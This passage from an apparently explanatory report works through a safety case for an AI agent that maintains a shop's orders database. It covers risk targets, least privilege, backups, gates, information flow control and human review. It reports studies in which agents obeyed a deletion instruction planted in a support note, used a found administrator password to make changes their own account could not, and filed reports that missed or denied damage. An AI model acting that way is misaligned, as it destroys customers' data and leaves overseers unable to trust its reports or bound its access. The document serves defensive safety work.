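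British safety law instead requires operators to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Since the 1949 court case *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, an operator has had to adopt a safeguard unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose a permanent loss of records would cost the shop $400,000, and a safeguard would reduce the expected frequency from 0.05 to 0.01 a year. The safeguard is worth 0.04 × $400,000, or $16,000 a year. The shop should clearly buy it for $10,000 a year and probably for $20,000 too, because a cost slightly above the benefit is not grossly disproportionate. It could refuse to pay $500,000 a year. There is no agreed ratio of cost to benefit above which a cost counts as grossly disproportionate.

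ALARP is useful for identifying cheap safeguards that have been left out. A shop that already meets its numerical target would still struggle to justify omitting a two-day delay on table deletions if the delay costs almost nothing. But the principle is a poor guide to whether the shop should use an agent at all, since a very dangerous deployment might pass because every further improvement is expensive. The British regulator's framework therefore treats some risks as unacceptable whatever the benefit.

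The calculation also depends on whose losses the shop includes. The $400,000 might cover only the shop's own lost sales and legal bills. Customers who can no longer prove a purchase may lose refunds and guarantees, and nobody asked them whether an agent should look after their records. If the shop leaves out their losses, it will buy too little protection.

Requiring only that the agent do no worse than the administrators or scripts it replaces assumes that the old risk was acceptable. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* notes that many of the systems used as baselines for AI were never formally certified. The organization also may not know what the old risk was. Suppose its administrator worked for five years without permanently losing a record. This is only weak evidence of how often the administrator loses records, because someone who loses them once in ten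 years on average has a 61% chance of such a run, and someone who loses them once in a hundred years has a 95% chance.

Scripts offer a better baseline for some of the work. The shop may have years of logs from the nightly script that used to delete abandoned carts, which could do nothing else. No script planned migrations, so scripts provide no baseline for the most dangerous tasks. Even if an agent failed only as often as the baseline, its failures could do more harm. In *AI in SRE*, a Google white paper on agents in production, Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues warn that an agent's failure can spread faster and further than a human operator's.

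The shop's best option is to use a numerical target for the top claim and apply ALARP as well. A reviewer can check evidence against the target, and ALARP requires the shop to keep reducing risk where reasonably practicable even after meeting it. The human baseline is mainly useful as a sanity check on the target.

### The shop's target

Before choosing a number, the shop has to decide which events to count. Reversibility is a clearer basis for that decision than severity, which depends on circumstances. Papapanagiotou and colleagues give the example of taking a group of servers out of service, which may be low-risk on a normal day and high-risk during a regional traffic peak. The shop might accept a ten-minute interruption of sales once a month, and it can treat a deletion as a warning if it fully restores the data. It can't restore secrecy after a disclosure, so disclosure needs its own,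 probably stricter, limit.

For customer records, the top claim could read:

- In the deployment described above, the agent causes a permanent loss of customer records no more than once in 20 years on average.

A loss is permanent if the shop has no way to restore the records. A missing order and a missing table each count as one event. This keeps the claim easy to check, but the shop would want a much lower limit for losing all its records.

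Once in 20 years is 0.05 a year. Dividing by the number of tasks gives the limit for an average task:

0.05 ÷ 73,000 ≈ 0.0000007, or about 7 in 10 million.

This target is fairly modest by industrial standards, though it looks extremely demanding. IEC 61508, an international standard for automatic protection systems, defines four levels of reliability. For a protective function that works continuously, the lowest level allows between one and ten dangerous failures per million hours. The shop's target, spread over all the hours in a year, comes to about six per million hours. The standard covers functions that protect people from injury, so the comparison only gives a sense of scale.

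Because the claim limits how often losses occur on average, a loss in the second year would be a reason to re-examine the claim but would not refute it. If losses occur independently at exactly the permitted rate, the shop has a 22% chance of at least one in the first five years.

If a supplier sold the same deployment to 1,000 similar shops and each met the target exactly, there would be 50 permanent losses a year. A regulator looking at all the shops might well want a stricter limit than any single owner would choose. Carlucci and colleagues separate losses to a developer from losses to society for a related reason.

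### Risk per task and risk per year

The expected number of losses in a year is the number of tasks multiplied by the average risk per task. Human administrators can complete only a limited number of tasks. An agent can complete many more, so it can cause far more losses even if it is as careful as a person on every task.

Suppose an administrator used to carry out 2,500 of these tasks a year and would permanently lose records once in 50 years on average. That is a risk of 8 in a million per task. An agent with the same risk per task and 73,000 tasks a year would cause about 0.58 losses a year, or one about every 20 months. To meet the shop's target, it would have to be nearly twelve times as reliable per task as the administrator. "No worse than a human" is therefore ambiguous until the shop specifies whether it means per task or per year, and the customers' exposure depends on the yearly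 figure.

Task volume can also rise without any decision about safety. Google Cloud's *AI in SRE*, a companion to the white paper, says that AI lets developers deliver orders of magnitude more code, which creates more opportunities for reliability problems. More code would probably mean more requests for migrations. If the shop's agent went from 200 to 800 tasks a day with the same risk per task, the expected rate would rise from once in 20 years to once in five, even with the model, prompt and permissions unchanged. The claim should therefore include a maximum number of tasks, and exceeding it should trigger a review.

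Tasks may also get longer. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which draws on millions of interactions, Claude Code is working on its own for longer. If a typical task at the shop grew from ten commands to forty, the agent would have four times as many opportunities to delete something in the same number of tasks. The shop could account for this by counting destructive commands as well as tasks.

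An average also hides how unevenly the risk is spread. Rebuilding an index does not normally destroy rows, but a migration that removes an old table can. If only 2% of the tasks, 1,460 a year, could permanently destroy records, the shop would meet its target with a risk of about 1 in 29,000 on each of them. That is still demanding, but about fifty times less strict than the limit for an average task. The shop may therefore gain more by reducing the number of tasks that can destroy records than by making the agent slightly more accurate at every task.

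## Limiting what the agent can reach and making damage reversible

The shop wants to claim that its agent permanently loses customer records no more than once in 20 years. It can support much of that claim without trusting the model, by arguing two things:

- The agent cannot reach the shop's backups, or anything else whose loss or disclosure would be final.
- The shop can restore whatever the agent can reach.

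If the agent's reach is limited and any damage it does can be reversed, the safety claim holds whether the agent makes a mistake, follows an injected instruction or sets out to do damage. The evidence concerns accounts, database settings and backups, which engineers can inspect and test like any other software.

Destroying a database takes almost no skill, so an argument that the model lacks the skill to do harm would fail. In Valkey, an in-memory data store, the single command `FLUSHDB` empties a database. Kaya and colleagues gave small models access to nine kinds of data store. On Valkey and on Kafka, which stores streams of messages, none of the four main models could complete half of a set of simple reads and edits. Yet on tasks that contained a hazard, these models permanently destroyed protected data in 19% of trials on Valkey and 17% on Kafka, nearly as often as on databases they could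 use well.

So the shop has to base its safety case on what the agent's credentials allow, because an agent cannot misuse a credential it does not have, however well it reasons (Noyan, 2026, *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*).

### Narrowing what the credentials allow

The agent first needs its own account. If it logs in as the administrator, it can do everything the administrator can, and the log cannot show whether the agent or the administrator deleted a table. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* recommends a distinct identity with its own keys for each agent. Its hypothetical example is a purchasing agent with broad access to a company's finances, email and contracts. An attacker who takes over a minor tool that the agent uses can then alter contracts and approve payments. The audit log looks normal because every action came from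 a trusted account. A separate account would let the company give the agent much narrower rights, though it would not prevent this attack by itself.

The shop could split the agent's work between two accounts. The everyday account runs the cart procedure and rebuilds indexes, but it cannot alter or drop a table. The migration account can alter only the tables named in a developer's request. When a developer requests a migration, a credential service that the agent cannot change issues a password for the migration account that expires after an hour (illustrative). In the earlier example, only 2% of the shop's tasks could permanently destroy records, so the agent would hold no credential that can drop a table during the other 98%.

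Expiry mainly protects against stolen and forgotten credentials. It does little against mistakes, because a bad command can finish in under a second. The same guidance warns against checking permissions only when the agent starts, since the agent may keep using an approval that no longer applies.

Noyan tested a finer version of this idea, in which a small language model reads each task's description and grants only the permissions the task seems to need. The data covered 15 kinds of permission and 600 office tasks at an invented company, with 100 of the tasks reserved for the test. Limits for each department removed 27.9% of the access, weighted by severity, that an agent with every permission would have had. Adding limits for each task raised this to 84.4%, though that figure includes permissions the software removed wrongly. At least one needed permission was missing in 21% of the tasks,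 above the 10% maximum Noyan had set in advance for real use. An attacker who can alter the task description can also still obtain extra access. The shop has only a handful of task types, so it can write the permissions for each by hand and avoid most of these errors.

After PocketOS, the shop also has to control which credentials the agent could find. The agent should run on a machine that stores no credentials except the agent's own and can connect only to the databases it works on. The agent should have no write access to the logs, as the agencies' guidance recommends.

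Tight limits tend to annoy people, who then remove them. Zhong and colleagues found 41 reports in which a sandbox, a restricted area for running an agent's commands, was a poor fit for the work. Some sandboxes blocked legitimate tasks such as building a project. The agent's software then offered to rerun the command outside the sandbox, and repeated offers pushed users to switch the sandbox off. The safety case should therefore cite the permissions actually in force. A nightly comparison of the database's permissions with the approved list would be better evidence than a design document.

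### Ways to undo a change

Databases have several ways to undo a change, and each covers different mistakes.

A transaction groups database statements so that either all of them take effect or none do. In PostgreSQL and SQLite, an agent that mistakenly drops a table inside a transaction can restore it by rolling back. MySQL and MariaDB automatically commit the current transaction before they drop a table, so a later rollback restores nothing. In all four databases, a rollback cannot undo a committed transaction.

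A snapshot is a copy of the data at one moment. By default, the Cassandra database takes a snapshot before it drops or empties a table, but not before it deletes or updates individual rows. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that combines snapshots with a holding area, where an agent's changes wait until the user accepts them. They tested it on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and in the other three the changes were still waiting for the user's review. A holding area suits files better than a live orders table, because customers need each order to take effect immediately.

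Log replay can recover changes made after the last backup. The database records every change in a log, so after a mistake, engineers can restore a full backup and replay the log up to the moment before the bad statement. For the shop, this recovers the sixteen hours of changes that a daily backup can miss. MySQL keeps the necessary log by default, but someone has to turn on log archiving in PostgreSQL and its equivalent in MariaDB.

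Some systems also delay deletion. ClickHouse, an analytics database, normally keeps a dropped table for eight minutes. That is long enough for an agent to notice and undo its own mistake, but too short if an accountant finds the mistake the next morning. The shop could have each migration move the old table to a holding area and let a separate job delete it after, say, 30 days. The agent would then never need permission to drop a table of customer records.

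None of this helps if the agent can also destroy the means of recovery. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, advises teams to put the recovery path outside the failure domain, meaning the set of things a single failure can reach. For the shop, this means storing backups and archived logs in a separate cloud account. The database server may add files there but may not delete them or shorten their retention period. The agent must also be unable to turn off the log.

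### An experiment on nine databases

Kaya and colleagues carried out the most direct test of these measures. They examined whether the model, a guard in front of the database or the database itself determines how much damage an agent's mistake causes. They registered their hypotheses and decision rules in October 2026, before the main runs, and sent a draft to the vendors in November.

The trials used an imaginary shop with production and staging data, and every fiftieth production record in each data set was marked as protected. The main measure was permanent loss, counted when an agent destroyed or altered protected records beyond what the task required and the database's own recovery features could not restore them. A program compared the data before and after each trial, so the agent's own report of what it did could not affect the score.

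One part of the study used no model. A script applied 22 typical mistakes to PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite under five permission setups:

- the account that the database provides out of the box
- an account with least privilege, as the vendor's documentation describes it
- a simple denylist, a filter that rejects commands containing forbidden patterns
- a stronger denylist
- least privilege together with the stronger denylist

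The researchers ran each setup with no prepared recovery and again with the vendor's minimum backup. This produced 792 combinations and 874 recovery drills.

The other part used live agents in 9,468 trials on nine data stores. The agents ran on six open-weight models. Five had between 4 and 12 billion parameters, and the sixth had 35 billion but used only about 3 billion at a time. Most trials used four of these models and compared the out-of-the-box account with a least-privilege account, with no prepared backup in either case. The core set had four simple tasks and eight with a hazard not mentioned in the prompt. In one of these, the agent had to free space on a disk that was 95% full. In another, it had to summarise support notes, one of which contained an instruction for automated assistants to delete every cancelled order and not mention it.

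### What backups and least privilege prevented

In the scripted part, most committed mistakes caused permanent loss when there was no backup: 17 of 21 applicable mistakes on PostgreSQL, 18 of 21 on both MySQL and MariaDB, and 15 of 17 on SQLite. With the vendor's minimum backup, none did on any of the four.

Least privilege gave much less complete protection. The researchers counted each mistake separately on PostgreSQL, MySQL and MariaDB, leaving out SQLite because it has no user accounts. Least privilege stopped all 12 attempts to drop a table or database and all 9 changes to a table's layout, but only 3 of 12 mass deletions and none of 6 mass updates. The stronger denylist stopped all 6 updates and half the deletions. This is weak evidence for the denylist, because the researchers wrote it in the same week as the mistakes, and commands written to evade it got through. Neither measure stopped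 a staging clean-up that ran against production by mistake, because the account had permission to run every statement in it.

The table gives results for the four main models on the core tasks, as shares of about 432 trials in each case. The last two columns leave out trials in which only a backup copy stored beside the live orders was lost.

| Data store | Permanent loss, out-of-the-box account | Permanent loss, least privilege | Loss of original records, out-of-the-box account | Loss of original records, least privilege |
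|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 0% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% |
| ClickHouse | 3.9% | 3.7% | 3.9% | 3.5% |
| Kafka | 11.3% | 0% | 3.2% | 0% |
| MongoDB | 6.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| MySQL | 15.3% | 6.9% | 7.2% | 6.7% |
| OpenSearch | 10.9% | 3.7% | 3.2% | 3.0% |
| PostgreSQL | 13.7% | 5.1% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| SQLite | 15.5% | no accounts | 6.2% | no accounts |
| Valkey | 13.2% | 0.2% | 11.1% | 0% |

Agents using the default account on Cassandra destroyed protected records in 14.4% of trials, but the automatic snapshots could restore every one.

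The choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of database. With the default account, permanent loss ranged from 3.0% to 16.8% across models. Model size made no clear difference. In a smaller comparison, related models with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters lost protected records in 12.0%, 10.8% and 12.7% of trials.

Of the 392 trials with permanent loss under the default account, 215 lost only the backup copy. In 154 of these, the prompt told the agent to remove everything except a list of tables, and the list omitted the backup. In the other 61, the agent deleted the backup to free disk space. These agents did roughly what the prompt asked, so a backup that an agent can delete is at risk even when the agent follows its instructions.

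Least privilege saved many of these backups. It also eliminated the loss of original records on Valkey and Kafka, because it withheld the commands that had caused nearly all of that loss. It made almost no difference to the original records on PostgreSQL, MySQL, OpenSearch and ClickHouse, where the agents did their damage by deleting or updating rows. The vendors' recommended accounts still allow this because ordinary applications need it. In 11 of the 21 PostgreSQL trials that lost original records, the agent had obeyed the instruction in the support note. When the agent had to free space and the database blocked it from dropping or emptying a table, the agent deleted rows from that table instead in 6 of 36 trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL.

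The shop's everyday account is stricter than these recommended accounts because it can delete rows only through the cart procedure, so the database would have blocked both kinds of deletion. The migration account cannot be as strict, because migrations need to change table layouts and least privilege in the study ruled out all such changes. On simple tasks, least privilege lowered the success rate by at most 9 percentage points on any data store.

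### Found passwords and missing reports

Kaya and colleagues also planted an administrator's password in an application table and designed one task to test whether an agent with least privilege would find and use it. None did in 288 trials on eight data stores (the task left out SQLite, which has no accounts), but hardly any agent looked in the table. In 127 of the trials, the agent guessed at other accounts instead, and the database refused every guess.

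Agents found the password more often during other tasks. It appeared in an agent's results in 106 of all 4,032 trials with least privilege, and the agent used it in 24. In 18 of those 24, a developer's request required a table change that the agent's own account could not make, so the agent searched the production tables, found the password and made the change as administrator. Two of the 24 trials ended in permanent loss. No limit on the agent's own account can prevent this, because the agent is logged in as a valid administrator. The shop has to show that no such password is stored anywhere the agent can read, including in the customer data.

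The agents' reports were a poor guide to what needed restoring. Of 739 trials with damage, at least 149 ended without a usable account of it. In 123 of these, the agent wrote no report, almost always because it had used up its 15 turns. At least 26 of the 616 reports the agents wrote missed or denied the damage. Several agents wrote that they had cleared the staging database when they had actually emptied the production database. The true numbers may be higher, because the researchers reread only the reports their software flagged.

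### How much of this applies to the shop

The study's most obvious limitation is that all six models were small and ran on one laptop. Kaya and colleagues did not test leading models or commercial agents. They used the models to generate realistic mistakes, so the shop cannot take 4.9% as the failure rate of its own agent on PostgreSQL. A stronger model might make fewer mistakes, though it might also be better at finding a password. But which model wrote a forbidden command does not affect whether the database refuses it. The safety case can therefore rely on the study for how permissions and backups work, but it needs other evidence for how often an agent goes wrong.

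The test setup also affected the results. MySQL keeps a log by default, but the researchers loaded their data with logging off and cleared the log before each trial, so lost data could not be recovered from it. On Valkey, they put production data in the database where every connection starts. Because of that layout, in 23 of the 57 Valkey trials that lost data, the agent meant to clear staging but emptied production.

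The researchers added some of the most useful analyses after seeing the first results, including the loss of original records, the password uses outside the special task, and the recovery figures for Cassandra and ClickHouse. Only three of the seven registered hypotheses met their decision rule, two of them largely because of how the researchers had set up the comparison. The trials were also far from independent, since different random seeds gave the same loss result at least 94% of the time. After allowing for this, the benefit of least privilege on the main measure was clear only on Valkey and Kafka.

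The authors develop LibreDB Studio, an open-source database tool, and sell a related product. They disclosed this, published their records and gave vendors 21 days to reply to a draft, and no reply reported a factual error. But they planned a human audit of the scoring and never reported it. The scripted results are probably the most reliable, since anyone can repeat them and they follow from documented features of each database.

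### Why a restore needs a drill

A backup file shows that the shop made a copy, but the shop has to restore it and check the result before using it as evidence of recovery. Kaya and colleagues had a similar problem in their own software, where the recovery step in their live-agent trials turned out to do nothing. Most of the data stores had no means of recovery anyway. For Cassandra and ClickHouse, they had to repeat the agents' commands later and then attempt recovery, so Cassandra's score of zero comes from these later drills.

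The drills also revealed faults that a list of backups would not show. When the script created a new administrator on MySQL or MariaDB, the tested restore brought back the data but left the new account in place. An attacker who had taken over an agent could have used that account to get back in. On Valkey, the command that empties every database also immediately replaced the default snapshot file with an empty one, so that file could no longer be used to restore the data.

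Jarmak argues that recovery tools are production code with real authority and that teams should test them accordingly. A drill can succeed even though the recovery depends on a credential that would let an attacker who stole it destroy the backups. The shop should therefore restore its data with accounts that the agent cannot obtain.

The drills in the study were fairly easy. Nobody placed an order between the backup and the mistake, and the researchers recovered the data either at once or after ten minutes. A better drill for the shop would go like this:

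1. Engineers copy the production database and run simulated customers against the copy.
2. They damage it using the same permissions as the agent's migration account.
3. The simulated customers keep ordering for six hours (illustrative) before anyone responds.
4. Someone restores the damaged records without losing the new orders and notes how long it took.
5. A program compares the result with a record of what the database should contain.

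The shop can estimate how reliable its restores must be. Suppose the agent wrongly destroys records in 1 in 500 of its 1,460 dangerous tasks each year, or about three times a year (the 1 in 500 is illustrative). To keep permanent losses to 0.05 a year, no more than about 1 restore in 58 may fail. If restores succeed or fail independently, the shop needs 174 successes in a row to be 95% confident of meeting that limit. This would take more than three years with weekly drills, but less than six months with an automatic nightly drill. The nightly drill would mainly test the files and the procedure, though, and would be a weak test of whether staff would notice the damage in time.

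### Harm that a restore cannot reverse

Restoring data helps only if someone notices that it is wrong. People will notice a missing table because the checkout stops working, but they may overlook a wrong price because it looks like a valid one. One task in the study asked agents to fix a failing revenue report. In 19 of 612 trials, the agent deleted live orders without touching any protected record, and the study's main measure missed all 19 cases.

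Even when staff notice a wrong edit, they may be unable to reverse it cleanly. Suppose a migration rounds every order total down to a whole dollar and an accountant finds out three weeks later. Restoring the whole database to its earlier state would erase three weeks of orders. Engineers would instead have to copy the old totals from a backup into the live table without overwriting refunds and corrections made since.

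If the accountant had found the error after four months, the shop might no longer have had a correct copy. Among the reports in which Zhong and colleagues could tell when users noticed the harm, 10% of users noticed it only later. An agent can also shorten the time that records are kept. In one of the database trials, an agent that had to free disk space cut the retention of a production audit log from seven days to four, so records would later have disappeared without a delete command. The shop could keep one backup a month for several years, but it might still lose changes made between backups.

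Restoring a backup cannot undo a disclosure. Although the shop can replace a leaked password, its customers cannot easily change their home addresses. Kaya and colleagues planned to measure whether agents disclosed protected records but never built the measure, so their study provides no evidence on this. The shop's best protection is to prevent the agent from reading personal details, for example by hiding the name and address columns from its account. This matters even if the agent behaves perfectly, because an outside supplier may host the model and would then receive every row the agent reads.

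Restoring a database also doesn't undo payments or messages. If the shop restores its database to 2:00, a card payment taken at 2:05 still stands, but the shop has lost its record of it. A billing program might then treat the order as unpaid and charge the customer again. Jarmak demonstrated a similar fault by stopping a worker program after it had requested a change in an outside system but before it had recorded the result. A simple recovery program repeated the request and reported success, while a more careful version left the matter for someone to resolve without repeating the request. The shop can refund a double charge, but it can't recall an email. If a warehouse company copies the order list every few minutes, a deletion may also spread to that company's system, which the shop has no right to restore.

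For disclosure, payments, messages and other companies' systems, the shop therefore has to rely almost entirely on limiting access. Its agent should have no key to the payment service and no way to send email. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* goes further, advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which on a strict reading would exclude an orders database. The shop could reply that a task's risk depends on what the agent's account can do. That is a good answer for cart clean-up, where the stored procedure limits the agent to old carts. It is much weaker for migrations, because the migration account must be able to change live orders and the database will accept wrong changes. The shop needs a way to catch those changes before they run.

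## Checking each action before it runs

An agent's proposal is only text until a program carries it out, so the shop can check each step of a migration before it runs. A fixed rule, a person or another model can do the checking.

### What a rule-based gate guarantees

A gate is a check outside the model that every proposed action must pass before it runs. In the simplest kind, a program applies a fixed rule. Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, states the guarantee as an invariant, something that is true at every step of every run. Let g(s, a) equal 1 if the rule rejects action a in state s, and 0 if it accepts it. Then, for every action a:

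- If a executes, then g(s, a) = 0.

This guarantee does not depend on the model, so, like a limit on permissions, it applies whatever led the agent to propose the action. It holds only if every relevant call goes through the gate and each action runs in the same state that the gate checked.

The shop would break the condition about calls if its agent could also reach the database through another tool or a password it had found. The condition about state is easier to overlook. Suppose the gate compares the old and new orders tables at 10:00, finds the same rows in both, and lets the agent delete the old table at 10:05. Any order saved to the old table during those five minutes is lost, even though the check was correct at 10:00. In a database such as PostgreSQL, engineers can prevent this by putting the comparison and the deletion in one transaction that locks the old table. The transaction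 then has to finish within five seconds, the longest the shop allows a lock to last.

Huang tried a gate on 456 recorded runs in which an agent served simulated customers of a phone company. The company's policy forbids restoring a phone line once the agent has read that the contract has ended. In 32 runs the agent read that the contract had ended, and in 30 of them it restored the line anyway. The benchmark scored 22 of those 30 runs as successes because it checked only the outcome. The gate rejected all 30 restorations when Huang replayed them. Huang did not continue the runs after the rejections, so the replay doesn't show what the agent would have done next.

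*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) reports a small test with live coding agents. A gate on destructive operations denied requests in 5 of 90 steps, seven times in one of them, and no forbidden operation got through. Without a gate, agents carried out forbidden operations in only 4 of 60 runs. The gate was the reason no forbidden operation ran, but the agents seldom attempted anything it had to block.

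### What a gate can decide about one deletion

Imagine that the agent proposes this statement during a migration:

`DELETE FROM orders WHERE status = 'cancelled' AND created_at < '2019-01-01';`

A gate can check that the developer's request names the orders table and that the statement has a clause limiting which rows it deletes. It can count the matching rows and block the deletion if there are more than, for example, 5,000. It can also confirm that every matching order is past its retention period and has a copy in the archive. The gate can read all of this from records.

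A checker may not be able to tell whether the developer wanted the deletion. One developer who asks the agent to "clear out the old cancelled orders" may want them deleted, while another may expect the agent to move them to the archive. Huang proves that if two situations look identical to a checker but call for different answers, the checker must be wrong in one of them. A stricter rule would therefore block the unwanted deletion only by also blocking the wanted one.

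A gate also relies on its records being correct. If the shop allows any deletion in staging, and someone has labelled a connection to the live database "staging", the gate will allow deletions from the live database. Huang separates a rule about the recorded state from the same rule about the actual state, and a gate enforces only the rule about the recorded state. The shop could make its gate check the identity reported by the database server, which is safer than trusting a label in a settings file, but someone has to configure that identity too and could get it wrong.

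Refusing calls also cannot make an action happen. Among the constraints that the shop derived with STPA, a gate can enforce the ban on deleting orders too early, but not the requirement to restore the old table layout when the checkout can no longer save orders. If the agent stops after a failed migration, there is no call to refuse, so the shop needs a separate program to restore the layout. The gate can still block a later step until an earlier one is on record, such as a deletion until the archive copy exists.

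An agent can obey a rule and still take the action the rule was meant to prevent. In one of Huang's recorded runs, the agent had to check a customer's data use before selling a top-up. It found that the customer had used 8.7 of 15 gigabytes, said that plenty remained, and then sold the top-up for $2. A gate that only required the shop's agent to count rows before a deletion would have the same weakness. The agent could count the rows, see a mismatch and delete them anyway, so the rule should test the result of the count.

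### Tracking where instructions and data come from

A support note in the orders database might contain an instruction to delete every cancelled order. If the agent follows it, the delete statement it proposes could be identical to one a developer had requested. The gate can distinguish the two only if it has a record of what the agent read before proposing the statement.

Information flow control supplies that knowledge by attaching labels to data and carrying them along as the agent works. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses confidentiality labels, which record who may read the data, and integrity labels, which record whether the data come from a trusted source. Under the integrity rule in *SPA* (2026), less trustworthy data should not influence actions that require more trustworthy inputs.

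When the agent combines data, the result takes the stricter label. Anything derived partly from untrusted text is untrusted. If Ana, Ben and Chloe may read one document and Ben, Chloe and Dan may read another, only Ben and Chloe may read a summary of both. Before each tool call, a program outside the model compares the labels with the tool's policy. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, describe two policies that cover most cases:

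- Trusted action: the call may run only if the agent chose it, and its important inputs, without the influence of untrusted data.
- Permitted flow: the call may send data only to people who are allowed to read them.

In the shop, the program would treat a developer's request as trusted, but not a customer's note. Once the agent had read the note, the program would block any further call to the migration tool. This would stop the attack even if nobody recognised it. It would also block much of the legitimate work, because an orders table is full of text that customers wrote.

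FIDES, a system by Costa and colleagues, reduces this problem by storing untrusted results in variables that the main model can pass to a tool without seeing the contents. If the model needs a fact from a variable, a second model with no tools can read the text and answer in a fixed format, such as a number. The shop could do something similar by having its query tool return only row counts and column names during migrations.

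FIDES, an information flow control system, stopped every injection in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. That result is now harder to interpret. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) compared two such systems on AgentDojo's messaging tasks, and every model it evaluated resisted all 105 attacks even with policy enforcement off. A benchmark can't measure what a policy adds when newer models pass without one. The design of information flow control is better evidence for it, provided that the labels are correct, the policies are suitable and the tools are trustworthy.

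It also requires a trustworthy request, and it does little to prevent honest mistakes. Costa and colleagues point out that a model may misread its user even when all the data are trusted. For example, a developer's badly worded request could by itself lead to a migration that rounds down every order total, and the labels would give no reason to block it.

These systems are often criticized for finishing fewer tasks, by up to 30% on AgentDojo according to Kolluri and colleagues. The researchers think this comparison is unfair because an agent without such a policy would in practice ask a person before every consequential action. An agent with labels has to ask only when the policy cannot determine whether an action is allowed. On AgentDojo, a basic version needed up to 1.5 times fewer approvals without completing fewer tasks. An agent that was told about the labels and policies, so that it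 could plan around them, needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES. The tests involved no people, and the researchers assumed that a person would approve every request in a successful run.

Doshi and colleagues propose deriving the rules from the hazard analysis, so that they cover more than prompt injection. Some rules would always block a flow of data, some would always allow it, and some would require a person to confirm it. A fourth kind would require a follow-up action. So far the researchers have checked this only in a formal model of the calendar agent, not with a real agent. In that model, the rules prevented the modelled leaks and still let the agent work.

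### Tying permission to fresh evidence

An approval can also go out of date. He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Assurance Boundary*, propose a scheme in which permission for a change is valid only together with the evidence that justified it. For one of the shop's migrations, it would work roughly as follows:

1. A program turns the agent's proposal into a contract that names the target, the conditions that must hold beforehand, the expected result and the way to undo it.
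2. Another program collects evidence, such as row counts and the developer's ticket, and computes a digest, a short fingerprint that changes if any of the evidence changes.
3. The system scores the contract for the number of resources affected, new privileges, sensitive data, difficulty of reversal and uncertainty. The score determines who must approve. Database migrations go to a group of automated validators and to people.
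4. If enough of the validators approve, no validator with a veto rejects the contract and the required people agree, the system signs a certificate that covers the contract, the digest, the version of the policy and an expiry time.
5. A broker, the only component that holds credentials for the infrastructure, checks the certificate. It then compares the live system with the evidence and runs the change only if the two still agree closely enough.

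This design addresses both conditions of the gate invariant. The agent has no credentials, so it cannot bypass the broker, and the comparison just before execution would catch the orders that arrived after 10:00. But the design does not ensure that the evidence is true. If the row counts were the database's quick estimates, the new table could still lack some orders even though the certificate was valid.

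He and Yu built a prototype on one workstation and submitted each of 500 proposed changes five times. Checking a certificate typically took 0.15 milliseconds, and getting approval from two of three validators typically took 185 milliseconds, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. The system chose the same approval path as human experts for 96.8% of the changes, and 0.4% of admissions were unsafe. However, the prototype only simulated changes to cloud systems and replayed recorded or artificial evidence. The 0.4% also appears to be a share of all admissions, in which case the shop could not use it to work out what share of unsafe proposals got through.

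### What a human reviewer can catch

The questions that rules leave open, such as whether the developer wanted the deletion, seem to need a person to answer them, and that person needs the right information. Grigorev, who approved the command that destroyed his course platform, needed the list of resources it would remove.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case. A user asks an agent to run a database migration with `make migrate`, and the agent proposes that command. The migration also drops three tables, which the command doesn't show. When the researchers first ran it in an isolated copy, the database shrank from 32 to 20 kilobytes, so their automated reviewer blocked the command. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the part of the migration that the user wanted.

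For each migration, the shop's administrator should therefore see:

- the developer's request in its original words
- the database's own report of which server it is
- the number of rows in each affected table before and after a trial run on a fresh copy
- any step that the shop could not undo
- the time of the last backup that the shop has successfully restored

The agent's explanation is less useful, and one that sounded sensible misled Grigorev. Researchers He and Yu likewise want people to sign a structured contract accompanied by its evidence instead of reading an agent's reasoning.

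Users of Claude Code accept 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably harmless, so that figure alone does not prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore arranged a study in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks, and one prompt in each session displayed a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

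The company was making the case for its own automated reviewer, and the testers had nothing of their own to lose. A shop administrator who would have to explain a missing orders table to the owner may well read more carefully. The decline over a session is harder to discount, because the administrator would get tired too. People also turn the prompts off altogether. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and in those sessions the condition that every call goes through the check does not hold.

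The more commands an agent proposes, the less attention reviewers can give each one. At 200 tasks a day and ten commands per task, the shop's agent would propose 2,000 commands daily. Reviewing each for 30 seconds would take almost 17 hours. But only about four tasks a day can permanently destroy records, and reviewing each of those for 15 minutes would take one hour. The shop has time to review its migrations carefully if nobody has to review the index rebuilds.

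Asking for approval of a whole migration instead of each statement in it would also help. Claude Code's users reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Part of the difference may be taste, since a plan offers more to disagree with. Kolluri and colleagues make a related suggestion for untrusted data. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can vouch for the email once instead of approving ten actions separately. This saves nine interruptions, but a careless approval then lets all ten actions through.

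### Automated reviewers and their error rates

An automated reviewer is a second model that reads a proposed action and allows or blocks it. It does not get tired as a human reviewer does, and it can take the user's intent into account, which a fixed rule cannot. It can also make mistakes. Its miss rate is the share of dangerous actions it allows, and its false-alarm rate is the share of safe actions it blocks.

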